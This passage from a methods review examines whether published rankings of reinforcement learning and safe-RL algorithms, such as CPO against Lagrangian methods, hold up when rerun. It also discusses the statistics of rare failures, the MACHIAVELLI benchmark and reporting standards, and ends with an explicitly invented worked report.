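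Agents can also be wrong when they reject a claim. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a falsification from the ICML challenge that the organisers withdrew because the reproduction had compared runtimes in different units. In the paper's own audit of 133 tables and figures, 85 checks failed, but 68 of those gave no reason to ask the authors for a correction or explanation. A check can fail because the data are private or the experiment takes too long to rerun, even when the published ranking is correct.

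### The missing random sample

Nobody has measured how often reruns overturn rankings of reinforcement learning algorithms across the field. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues came closest to the right sampling method in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, where they drew 100 empirical papers at random. But their agents compared the papers' claims with the code and did not retrain the competing methods.

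A random sample of 100 published leads would be enough to estimate the rate to within about 10 percentage points, if each rerun gave a clear answer. The main obstacle is computing time. At the rate of Agarwal and colleagues' project, running two algorithms 100 times each on all 26 games of Atari 100k takes roughly 700 to 1,000 processor-days, so a hundred such comparisons would take 70,000 to 100,000. Running each algorithm five times would take one-twentieth as long, but chance would then reverse many correct rankings where the true gap is small.

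Reruns with ordinary changes, such as equal tuning, corrected code or more runs, have overturned published leads on Atari, in simulated control, in team games and in language-model training. A lead reported in a single paper is therefore weak evidence that the new algorithm is better, particularly when the gap is small. But the existing reruns are not enough to show either that most published rankings are wrong or that few are.

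## Whether rankings of safety methods can be trusted

Some reinforcement learning methods are designed to keep agents safe while they learn. Researchers rank them using the same kinds of experiments and tables as other methods, so if reruns change ordinary rankings, they might change safety rankings too. The best-documented case is constrained policy optimization (CPO). In 2017, CPO enforced safety limits better than a simpler method, but in a benchmark study co-written by CPO's lead inventor two years later, the simpler method enforced them better.

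### Return under a cost limit

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the environment gives the agent a cost as well as a reward at each step. The cost is often 1 when the agent does something unsafe, such as entering a danger zone, and 0 otherwise. The problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where π is the policy, J(π) is its expected return, C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is a limit that the designer chooses. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, the agent may spend 25 steps per episode in danger on average.

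A simpler method subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step, but the right penalty is hard to guess. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Constrained Policy Optimization* with a simulated four-legged robot rewarded for running in a circle wider than its safe zone. The robot took a very large number of unsafe steps when the penalty weight was 1, and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5.

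*Lagrangian methods* adjust the penalty during training. The agent learns from reward − λ × cost, and after each batch of experience the program updates λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d))

C is the measured cost and α is a learning rate. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) interprets λ as the price of violating the limit. If λ is 0.5, α is 0.01 and the limit is 25, a cost of 85 raises λ to 1.1. If the cost then falls to 15, λ drops to 1.0. Because λ rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, violations during training are to be expected.

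CPO tries to stay near the limit at every update. It extends TRPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy. Among the policies within that distance, CPO looks for the one with the highest expected advantage whose predicted cost is acceptable:

C(old policy) + (average cost advantage) / (1 − γ) ≤ d

The *cost advantage* of an action is how much more future cost it leads to than the old policy's usual behaviour, and γ is the discount factor. Solving the problem exactly is impractical for a neural network, so CPO solves a simplified version and then shortens the step until its estimates meet both conditions. If no permitted step would bring the cost back under the limit, CPO makes an update that only reduces cost.

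### CPO's standing from 2017 to 2025

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian baseline that used the same TRPO-style updates. They tested five combinations of robot and task, with five runs for the simplest robot and ten for the others. CPO held the cost close to the limit, while the baseline often overshot or overcorrected before settling. The researchers concluded that CPO was generally better at enforcing limits and gave up no return. On four of the five tasks, however, the cost they plotted was the true cost plus a learned prediction of future danger, which CPO used as a safety margin.

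OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) provided a harder test, with 18 safety-limited tasks in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box past hazards. The layout changes every episode. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei trained five algorithms three times on each task, with a cost limit of 25. The table gives averages as a share of the result for ordinary PPO, which ignores cost. "Violation" is the final policy's cost above the limit, and "cost rate" is the average cost per step over all of training.

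| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO kept most of the return but also most of the constraint violation. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that respects it, which puts both Lagrangian methods above CPO. They say this contradicts the 2017 result. CPO also had a worse cost rate, which matters because the original claim was about safety during training.

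This is a clear reversal, but on different tasks. Ray and colleagues suggest that approximation errors in CPO matter more in these harder environments. They also left out the learned danger predictor, but that alone probably doesn't explain the failure, because CPO nearly satisfied its limits without it in 2017. They didn't retrain the methods on the original circle-running and apple-gathering tasks in the 2019 study, so CPO may still be better there.

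*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) built seven safety methods on the same TRPO code and set the cost limit to zero. On tasks where nine robots had to reach goals among fixed hazards, CPO earned a higher return than TRPO-Lagrangian with all nine robots, while TRPO-Lagrangian had the lower final cost with seven. This resembles the Safety Gym result, but *GUARD* is partly built on Safety Gym's code, and each score averages only two runs.

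The pattern changed on tasks that did not involve robots. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on planning problems such as running power stations, blending fuels and ordering stock. Across its 11 test cases, two of which are variants of other tasks, CPO had the lower cost on four, TRPO-Lagrangian on two, and they tied on five. TRPO-Lagrangian, which had been cautious and low-scoring on the robot tasks, had the higher reward on seven.

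TRPO-Lagrangian's lead over CPO depends on the scoring rule. Ramanujam and colleagues call a method *Pareto-efficient* on a task if no other method has both a higher reward and a lower cost. By their count, TRPO-Lagrangian is Pareto-efficient on eight of the 11 test cases and CPO on two. But if methods must first meet their cost limit of 25 and are then ranked by reward, TRPO-Lagrangian beats CPO on four test cases, CPO wins on three, and neither meets the limit on the other four.

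Ramanujam and colleagues pick an overall winner by rescaling reward and cost to lie between 0 and 1, then finding which method leads over the widest range of weights on the two. This can also produce strange results. On a maintenance-scheduling task, the winners were two versions of SAC with a cost of 11,461, more than 450 times the limit. The researchers acknowledge that rescaling can shrink large differences in cost and favour methods with high rewards.

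### Who wins depends on the limit

One task in *GUARD* shows how much the ranking of methods can depend on the weight given to safety. A two-legged robot called Walker has to reach goals while eight moving danger zones, called "ghosts", slowly follow it. CPO had a higher return than TRPO-Lagrangian (60.1 versus 33.3) but also a higher safety cost (9.2 versus 2.5).

If each unit of cost is worth λ points of return, the two methods tie when

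60.1 − 9.2λ = 33.3 − 2.5λ

which gives λ = 4.0. CPO wins when cost matters less than that, and TRPO-Lagrangian wins when it matters more. But ordinary TRPO, with a return of 63.2 and a cost of 9.9, beats CPO at any price below about 4.6. Since TRPO-Lagrangian beats CPO at any price above 4.0, CPO can never come first of the three by this kind of score.

CPO can rank first if the designer sets a hard limit instead. The table below lists the agent with the highest return among those that meet each limit. TRPO-FAC is a Lagrangian variant that learns a separate penalty weight for each state.

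| Cost limit | Highest return | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | TRPO | 63.2 | 9.9 |
| 9.5 | CPO | 60.1 | 9.2 |
| 5 | TRPO-FAC | 45.0 | 4.9 |
| 3 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.3 | 2.5 |
| 0 | no method qualifies | – | – |

A different method wins under each of four limits, and no method succeeded under the limit used in training. The table can help readers choose among these particular agents, but it doesn't rank the algorithms at each limit. TRPO-Lagrangian, for example, would probably have earned more reward if Zhao and colleagues had trained it with a limit of 9.5.

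Rankings can also depend on whether safety is measured in the finished agent or during training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compare only the return and cost of the final policy. On *GUARD*'s humanoid robot with fixed hazards, CPO's final cost was lower than TRPO-Lagrangian's (6.1 against 7.7), but its average cost over training was higher (0.0074 per step against 0.0066). A company would care about both costs if it trained on a real robot, but only about the final cost if it trained in simulation.

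### The argument for distrusting safety rankings

The general argument from algorithm rankings to safety rankings has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers compare safety methods by training agents and tabulating their scores, as they do with other algorithms.
2. Luck, code details, unequal tuning and the choice of tasks therefore affect these comparisons as well.
3. Safety comparisons have further uncertainty, because they weigh two goals and because the worst failures may be too rare to count.
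4. So a published order of safety methods deserves little trust until someone has rerun it.

The history of CPO fits this argument well, but one case can't establish it. Each premise also faces a serious objection.

### Formal guarantees

Not all confidence in a safety method comes from a score table. Some methods have mathematical guarantees, which hold no matter how the method ranks. CPO is one of them. Achiam and colleagues proved that after each ideal update the new policy's cost satisfies

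C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies. The last quantity, ε, is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any situation.

With *GUARD*'s settings, δ = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is 0.2 × 0.99 × ε / 0.0001, or 1,980ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cost cannot exceed 100. So with a limit of zero, the guarantee rules nothing out once ε reaches about 0.05, a twentieth of the cost of one unsafe step. The guarantee also applies only to the exact update, not to the approximation that the program computes. These weaknesses help explain how CPO could break its cost limits in Safety Gym despite its guarantee, while Lagrangian methods without one mostly kept to theirs.

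Other guarantees may be much more useful. Kushwaha and colleagues describe methods that check each action before the agent takes it, and a framework that guarantees a quadrotor drone stays within set bounds. Confidence in such a method depends on how accurate its model of the drone is, and rerunning a benchmark would provide little evidence about that. The first premise is therefore true of most methods in these benchmarks but not of every safety method.

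### Gaps too large to be luck

Small experiments can still rank methods reliably if the differences between them are large enough. Suppose two methods truly differ by three standard deviations and each gets three runs. The worse method would come out ahead about once in 8,000 comparisons, by the formula for chance reversals given earlier.

CPO's average violation in Safety Gym was 33 times TRPO-Lagrangian's over all 18 tasks, and the true gap may well be that large. The ratio was 25 for the simplest robot, 16 for the wheeled one and 56 for the four-legged one. Three runs per task are few, but lucky seeds are very unlikely to explain why CPO did worse with every kind of robot.

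Large gaps protect less well against the other sources of error. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warn that their results don't show the best each could do, so better settings might narrow CPO's gap. More runs would not show whether they do, and would not have shown that the two methods compare differently on planning problems.

Smaller differences between safety methods may be due to chance. In Tomilin and colleagues' *CRAX* benchmark, the 95% interval with two runs was plus or minus about 90% of the average score. If *GUARD*'s costs vary as much, even costs of 2.5 and 9.2 on the same task have overlapping intervals. *GUARD*'s comparison of the two methods is more convincing across nine robots than on any one of them.

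Having two goals can make a ranking more secure. If one method has both a higher return and a lower cost than another, it ranks higher however the two goals are weighted, as CPO did against TRPO-Lagrangian in the final test on *GUARD*'s humanoid. With these robots, though, each method is usually better on only one of the two, so the ranking depends on the weights.

An agent can also violate few constraints by doing very little. On Safety Gym's four-legged robot, TRPO-Lagrangian had only 2% of PPO's constraint violation but only 5% of its return, and PPO-Lagrangian's return was zero. CPO earned 55% of PPO's return, but its violation was slightly larger than PPO's, so none of the three safety methods produced a robot that was both safe and useful.

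### Telling a 1% failure rate from a 2% one

Suppose that method A fails in 1% of trials and method B in 2%, so B is twice as dangerous. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of trials each method needs is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.02, this is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 trials per method. For failure rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, it is about 23,500 trials per method.

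| Trials per method | Expected failures, A and B | Safer method has more failures | Equal number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 and 2 | 18% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 10 and 20 | about 3% | about 1% |

With 100 trials per method, the safer method ranks higher only about 61% of the time. With 1,000 trials per method, the ranking is usually correct, but the difference would be statistically significant on a standard test slightly less than half the time.

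A perfect record can also be weak evidence of safety. Method B has a 13% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure. If a method has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, so a method with no failures in 100 trials could still have a failure rate of about 3%.

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but repeated trials of one trained agent are not independent evidence about the method that trained it. For example, a method might have a 90% chance of producing an agent that never fails and a 10% chance of producing one that fails in 10% of trials. Its overall failure rate would be 1%. Someone who trained one agent and tested it 2,300 times would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures and a 10% chance of seeing about 230. Even with three training runs, there would be a 73% chance that none produced the faulty agent. Extra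 tests usually take far fewer resources than extra training runs, so researchers may be tempted to add tests when they need more training runs.

However, the benchmarks described above mostly avoid this problem, because they don't measure rare failures. A limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode concerns frequent, minor mishaps, which are easy to count. That makes the rankings more precise but less relevant to disasters. An agent that spends 25 steps in danger in every episode has the same average cost as one that is safe in 39 of 40 episodes and in danger for all 1,000 steps of the other. Ray and colleagues mention limits that would distinguish these agents, such as a cap on the probability of a high total cost or on the average cost of the worst episodes, but they use the plain average in their own experiments.

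### The MACHIAVELLI games

MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark of 134 text adventure games that measures how many points an agent earns and how harmfully it behaves. Its developers reported that agents trained to maximise points behaved less morally than agents choosing at random, and that language models earned more points and behaved better than the random agents. Critics have objected to how the developers chose the games and trained the agents.

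The headline results cover 30 of the 134 games, and the developers picked those 30 because agents trained for points behaved badly in them. This selection can create the reported effect. If the link between points and harm were normally distributed across all 134 games with an average of zero, the 30 games with the strongest link would still average about 1.3 standard deviations above zero.

Choosing games where points and morality conflict is reasonable if the question is what agents do in such conflicts. The results can support a claim about those games, but the broader claim that training for reward generally makes agents less moral than random ones would require results from the other 104 games.

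The comparison between trained agents and language models is also hard to interpret, because a difference in behaviour could come from the training, the memory or the type of agent. The reinforcement learning agents played each game hundreds of times or more, and the developers kept the version with the best training score. The language models had no practice and saw only the current scene, with no memory of earlier ones. The comparison between language models and random agents is fairer on this point, since neither practised, but it still depends on the choice of games.

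This case supports the first two premises of the argument, particularly for unequal training and the choice of tasks. It doesn't support the idea that seed noise was to blame. It also isn't an example of an overturned ranking, because the criticism shows only that the evidence doesn't establish the general claim. Showing that the claim is false would require results from all the games, with more comparable agents.

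### Safety training for language models

Developers use methods such as PPO and DPO to train language models to refuse dangerous requests. Comparisons of these methods must also account for both safety and usefulness, because a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer but is useless. A ranking based only on harmful answers would favor that model, much as a ranking based only on safety violations favors a robot that stays still.

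The tests are often too small to detect the differences that matter. Suppose one model answers 4% of harmful requests and another answers 6%, and each is tested on 300 requests. The 2-point gap is only 1.1 times its standard error. Detecting it reliably would take about 1,900 requests per model, or somewhat fewer if both models receive the same requests and tend to fail on the same ones.

Li compared variants of DPO on maths problems and did not establish that any of them beat the original, even with five training runs of each. This may not hold for refusals, but it suggests that a small lead for a new DPO variant in safety training is weak evidence without several training runs.

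### Whether a method works and whether it is the best

The argument's conclusion does not distinguish between trust that a safety method makes agents safer than they would be without it and trust that it does so better than a rival method. The first usually needs much less evidence, because the difference between using a safety method and using none tends to be larger than the difference between two safety methods.

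In *GUARD*, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower final cost than ordinary TRPO on all nine robots with fixed hazards. If the method made no difference, that would happen by chance only once in 512 times, so two runs per robot are enough to show that it has an effect. CPO had a lower cost than TRPO on seven of the nine and a slightly higher cost on the other two, so the evidence that it made the robots safer is noticeably weaker. TRPO-Lagrangian also had a lower return than TRPO on all nine, so its robots may have been safer partly because they moved less.

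"Works" can also mean that a method meets the limit, which is a harder standard. No method in *GUARD* reached a cost of zero on any of these robots. In Safety Gym, the two Lagrangian methods removed about 97 to 98% of PPO's excess cost. That is good evidence that both work in this sense on average, but it is much less certain which of the two is better.

A method can rank first even when every method in the ranking did badly. On *SafeOR-Gym*'s stock-ordering task, the best reinforcement learning method earned a reward of 7,599. Ramanujam and colleagues also tried a textbook rule that orders a fixed quantity whenever stock falls below a threshold. It earned 10,949, close to the best possible 11,266.

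Some safety rankings therefore deserve trust before anyone reruns them. A narrow lead from two or three runs deserves little trust until then, as does an order that changes with the weight given to safety violations. A gap like the one in Safety Gym deserves more, at least for robots on similar tasks. Even a rerun's findings may not apply to other tasks. The 2019 study corrected the impression that CPO was the safer method, but the trade of return for safety that it found in Lagrangian methods did not always hold for power stations and factories.

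## Reporting standards that would make comparisons hold up

Each cause of changed rankings needs its own remedy. More runs would not have exposed the DeepSpeed bug that lowered the supervised baselines, and a baseline with a badly chosen learning rate would still have done poorly with correct code. Researchers have proposed a standard for each problem, but each standard has drawbacks and leaves something unsolved.

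### Intervals and individual runs

The usual remedy for random variation between runs is to publish a confidence interval with every score and release the scores of all the individual runs. Both take almost no extra work once the runs exist. When Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed nine algorithms on the DeepMind Control Suite, the developers of six supplied scores from individual runs. The team had to use a different kind of interval for the other three.

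Narrowing the interval takes a lot of compute because it requires more runs. On a single task with roughly bell-shaped scores, a 95% interval extends t × s/√n on either side of the mean, where s is the standard deviation between runs, n is the number of runs, and t depends on n. Going from three runs to ten lowers t from 4.30 to 2.26 and shrinks the interval from 2.5 standard deviations each way to 0.7. Five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games already take over 1,000 GPU-days.

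An interval can still be misleading if the runs include no rare failures. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task on which about 5% of runs go very badly. A set of ten runs includes none of these failures about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). In one such set, all four kinds of interval overestimated performance and excluded the true average. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals.

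The interquartile mean can make this problem worse, because it drops the lowest quarter of scores. Patterson and colleagues saw rare, catastrophic DQN failures in nearly every environment they tested, including agents that learned to jump off a cliff immediately. Those runs matter most in a safety comparison. One remedy is a *tolerance interval*, a range that should contain a stated share of all agents, such as 90%. Unlike a confidence interval, it doesn't shrink towards zero width as runs accumulate, because it describes how much the agents differ.

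### Shared code and tuned ablations

To address differences in code, researchers can implement all methods in a single program and run ablations, which test a method with a component removed. This requires reimplementing rival methods and doing extra tuning. Patterson and colleagues list untuned ablations as a common error, since the developers chose the hyperparameters with the missing component in place. Even in shared code, using the same settings for every method can favour one of them.

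Omitting a detail from a paper can change the result of a rerun, as Patterson and colleagues found when they compared SAC with DDPG on HalfCheetah. The 2018 paper that introduced SAC had reported a clear lead over DDPG with five runs. When they followed the paper's description with 30 runs, SAC scored lower than published. They then found that several examples in the SAC code took random actions for the first 10,000 steps, which the paper had not mentioned. Adding this phase reproduced the published average but not the narrow spread. They came closest to both by keeping only the best five of 30 runs, though this doesn't prove that the original team did so.

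DDPG also had problems, including a possible bug in how its program handled time limits. With tuned settings, a different kind of exploration noise, and no random phase for either algorithm, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better. The advantage of that noise became known only around the time of the SAC paper, so that paper could hardly have used it. This is one task, but a full list of implementation steps and a tuned baseline would have changed readers' conclusions.

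### Equal and stated tuning budgets

Omi and colleagues ask researchers to report the range of settings they searched, the search method, the number of trials and the rule for choosing the final model. Patterson and colleagues add that, at a minimum, every algorithm should get the same number of settings. If an algorithm with one hyperparameter gets six values, a rival with two hyperparameters should get something like three values of one combined with two of the other.

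Equal numbers of settings matter partly because the best of many noisy scores is too high. Suppose that 25 settings are equally good and each gets three runs. The best average will exceed the true one by about 1.1 standard deviations of a single run through luck alone, compared with about 0.7 for five settings. The standard remedy is to use a few runs to choose a setting, then discard those scores and train the chosen setting again with new seeds.

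This gives an unbiased score for the chosen setting, but the choice may be wrong. Repeating the whole search would show how much the choice matters, but 100 repeats with 25 settings and ten runs per setting would take 25,000 runs. Patterson and colleagues suggest resampling the original 250 runs instead and picking the best setting each time.

Tuning usually takes the most compute. Omi and colleagues used about six GPU-hours per policy on average. At that rate, 50 trials for each of two algorithms on 12 datasets would take about 7,000 GPU-hours, and budget curves would not add to that total.

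However, an equal number of trials doesn't guarantee equally suitable search ranges. Omi and colleagues checked theirs by counting how often a trial had a setting near the edge of its range. The best tenth of trials did so only slightly more often than trials overall, with a median difference of 0.1 percentage points, so the ranges were probably wide enough. Any team with a finished search can make the same check without running more trials.

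### Tasks fixed in advance

Patterson and colleagues warn against running an experiment without a hypothesis and then looking for a measure or environment on which the new algorithm wins. Publishing the tasks, the main measure and the training length before the experiment prevents this. This requires no computation, but the team may have to publish a result it dislikes.

Tuning on separate tasks keeps settings from being fitted to the tasks that produce the final scores. The original Atari proposal set aside five games for tuning. According to Castro, this practice has become less common, and many papers now use one set of games for both tuning and evaluation. Separate tuning usually lowers the scores, and there is little evidence on how to choose the tuning tasks. Fixing the tasks also doesn't show that they were worth testing on. Voelcker and colleagues conclude their study of the two Hoppers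 by saying that nobody has properly worked out what benchmarks in this field represent.

### Four proposals compared

The easiest proposal to adopt is *rliable*, the free Python library that Agarwal and colleagues released with their paper. It computes interquartile means, bootstrap intervals and performance profiles from a table of scores. But it can't correct for an untuned baseline, which will produce a narrow interval around a misleading number.

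The guide by Patterson and colleagues covers far more, including the number of runs, tuning, code and the choice of environments. They consider five runs insufficient for strong claims in almost all cases, and warn that even 30 can be too few when scores are heavily skewed. They also reject lack of computing power as an excuse, pointing out that a laboratory that can afford only one rat has to do different research. The guide's weakness is that it relies on judgement and nobody enforces it.

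In its 2021 checklist, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks authors whether they report error bars. Agarwal and colleagues welcomed this because a conference can give researchers an incentive that advice cannot. But an author can truthfully answer yes with only three runs and error bars of one standard error, which are much narrower than a 95% confidence interval.

Of the four recommendations, only the advice from Omi and colleagues to use 25 to 50 trials gives a number for tuning. It includes little guidance on seeds, and *rliable* doesn't address tuning, so the two work well together. The only conflict is that both use computing time. With 100 training runs per algorithm on a task, a team could try 25 settings three times each and give the chosen setting 25 new runs.

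### What papers did in 2025 and 2026

There seems to be no survey of how many recent papers follow these standards, so the evidence on adoption comes from individual cases. Omi and colleagues report interquartile means, optimality gaps and bootstrap intervals. Castro also uses interquartile means with stratified bootstrap intervals, but with only five runs per game. Bae and colleagues published a budget curve for their own method, using a procedure that was then only a year old.

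The number of runs still varies widely, from 30 per method in the paper on multi-agent world models to two in Sepúlveda and Ruz's study and effectively one for Li's largest language models. These papers are not a representative sample, but they suggest that researchers have adopted better statistics more readily than larger experiments. A plausible reason is that a statistics library takes an afternoon to learn, while extra runs can take months. Incentives may also play a part, since Agarwal and colleagues note that rigorous evaluation generally leads to more modest claims.

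### The RoboEval rerun

The 2026 RoboEval challenge, a robotics contest, showed what an organised rerun can do. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (Larchenko, 2026) describes it from the winner's side. The contest had eight simulated tasks for a pair of robot arms, such as lifting a pot or handing over a rod. Scores run up to 1 and combine success with safety, efficiency and coordination. A seed in this contest sets the positions of the objects, not the randomness in training.

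Teams ran their own policies on 50 published seeds per task, and the top three scores were within 0.002 of each other. The organisers then reran those three entries, unchanged, on 1,000 unpublished seeds per task that they had chosen before any run.

| Entry | Score, 50 public seeds | Score, 1,000 unpublished seeds | Success, unpublished seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larchenko | 0.987 | 0.988 | 99.3% |
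| Metric AI Lab | 0.986 | 0.982 | 99.1% |
| LocalModels | 0.987 | 0.978 | 98.9% |

The second and third entries swapped places in the rerun. Larchenko estimates that a score from 50 seeds per task varies by about 0.005 either way. Twenty times as many seeds should cut that to about 0.001, which is small enough to detect gaps of 0.004 and 0.006. The organisers compared the entries on the same seeds, and the 95% interval for every pairwise difference excluded zero. The rerun used 24,000 episodes and required no training.

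Larchenko used a similar safeguard while developing the winning policy, adopting a change only if it won again on fresh seeds. With dozens of candidates only about 0.005 apart, the top result on any one set of seeds is often due to luck.

The contest tested one finished policy per team, so it shows which policy is better on these tasks but not which training method is. Larchenko's policy took about 600 GPU-hours to train and averages the weights of two saved versions. A second training run with the same method might have scored lower than the other entries, and checking would require retraining all three entries several times. The final gaps are also small in practice, since the winner failed about seven times in 1,000 episodes and the third entry about 11 times.

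### Significance tests or intervals alone

Colas and colleagues want researchers to run a significance test before they claim that one algorithm is better. They recommend Welch's t-test with a threshold below 5% and a correction for the number of comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues advise against such tests because readers tend to treat "not significant" as "no difference", and because even a trivial gap becomes significant with enough runs. They recommend reporting confidence intervals instead, so that readers can judge the size of the gap.

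Reporting a 95% interval instead of a p-value makes little mathematical difference, because the interval for a difference excludes zero exactly when the matching test gives p below 0.05. Intervals therefore don't prevent false positives. When Colas and colleagues compared DDPG with itself, both the t-test and the bootstrap interval (259 to 1,564 points) wrongly indicated a difference. In repeated draws of five runs each, the bootstrap gave a false positive about 10% of the time, roughly twice its intended rate.

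But tests can also miss real differences. In the same team's comparison of two kinds of exploration noise, the bootstrap interval excluded zero with five runs (795 to 2,692), while the t-test needed ten runs to detect the difference. This one case doesn't show that the bootstrap is more reliable, because a method that finds differences too readily will sometimes be right.

The two sides disagree about whether a paper should conclude with a yes-or-no answer. Patterson and colleagues prefer an interval around the difference between two algorithms, because it shows how large the gap might be. They also cite simulations in which a result with p = 0.05 is a false alarm as often as 26% of the time.

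Intervals are the better default, but Colas and colleagues are right about small samples. With a few runs on a single task, an interval based on the t-distribution is safer than a bootstrap. Comparing five algorithms with one baseline requires wider intervals or a stricter test. A yes-or-no rule makes most sense when somebody has to make a decision, as the RoboEval organisers did in awarding first place.

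### Ranking algorithms or explaining them

Some researchers think that better rankings are the wrong goal. *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) examines why rigorous benchmarking takes so much computation, concludes that the amount will often be prohibitive, and argues for an additional kind of experiment. Castro also objects to the computation required, and argues that chasing high scores encourages overfitting to benchmarks and reveals little about why an agent succeeds, which people need to know to use a method on a new problem.

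They favour *scientific testing* instead, in which an experiment tests a hypothesis about why an algorithm behaves as it does. Patterson and colleagues give the "deadly triad" as an example. Learning often fails when an algorithm updates its estimates using other estimates it has made, learns from data collected by a different policy, and relies on an approximation such as a neural network. Baird's counterexample shows this failure in a problem with only seven states. Anyone designing a new algorithm can use this finding without a ranking.

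Small problems also make large samples practical. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on MountainCar to plot the full range of outcomes, which would be infeasible on the full Atari benchmark. They quote Hooker, who in 1995 compared algorithm contests to an engineering science based entirely on competitions to build whole bridges. Engineers in such a field would run few experiments a year and learn little about materials.

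Someone choosing an algorithm still needs to know which one works better, and an explanation rarely settles that. Explanations can also fail when experiments are rerun, as happened with the claim that clipping accounts for PPO's success, and testing them can take as many runs as comparing algorithms. Castro also recommends analysing each game separately instead of relying on averages, but this leaves the results more exposed to luck.

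The two aims are compatible, and Jordan and colleagues want to add to benchmarking, not replace it. The practical dispute is over what reviewers should demand. Patterson and colleagues object when reviewers reject new ideas for not topping a benchmark table. They would accept a clear demonstration that an idea fixes a specific problem, with benchmarks as a check that nothing is obviously broken. That standard is sensible for a paper that offers an idea, but a paper that recommends an algorithm for use makes a claim about rank and needs the runs and tuning to support it.

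### A worked report on two safety methods

Suppose a team develops a constrained method, N, and compares it with a Lagrangian baseline, L. Both have a target of at most 25 unsafe steps per episode. A third method, N-minus, is N without its new component. All the numbers are invented.

| Item | What the team reports |
|---|---|
| Main measure | average cost per episode of the final policy, chosen in advance |
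| Tasks | 4 for tuning and 12 others for testing, all named before training |
| Code | one published program for all three versions |
| Tuning | 30 settings per version, with 3 runs on each tuning task (1,080 runs) |
| Choice of setting | highest return among settings with an average cost of 25 or less |
| Final runs | 20 new runs per version on each test task (720 runs), 100 test episodes each |
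| Released data | every run's scores, the ranges searched and the budget curves |

If each run takes two GPU-hours, the whole study takes 3,600. Each version has 240 final runs, and the main results are as follows.

| Measure | L | N | N minus L (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 24.0 | 21.0 | −3.0 (−4.6 to −1.4) |
| Return, as a share of ordinary PPO's | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.02 (−0.05 to 0.01) |
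| Runs with average cost above 25 | 45% | 33% | −12 points (−21 to −3) |
| Runs with average cost above 50 | 2 of 240 | 5 of 240 | +1 point (−1 to 4) |

N-minus has an average cost of 23.5, which is 2.5 more than N's (interval 0.9 to 4.1), so the new component seems to account for most of the improvement. N has the lower cost on nine of the 12 tasks. An interval that also allows for differences between tasks runs from −5.6 to −0.4, but it applies to other tasks only if these 12 are typical of them. With three runs per task instead of 20, the main interval would have been about −7.1 to 1.1, and the team could not have determined which method had the lower cost.

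The report supports the claim that, on these 12 tasks, N's final policies have an average cost 1.4 to 4.6 lower than L's and a return lower than L's by at most about 5% of PPO's return. Both results are for a cost limit of 25, with 30 settings per method chosen on other tasks. The claim doesn't cover other cost limits or safety during training.

The comparison also does not show that N is less likely to produce a very unsafe agent. Five of N's runs went above twice the limit, compared with two of L's, and the interval is consistent with either method being worse. If these are the true rates, confirming the difference would take about 1,400 runs per method, six times as many as the team had. A company that worries mainly about the occasional very unsafe agent should not choose N based on this evidence.
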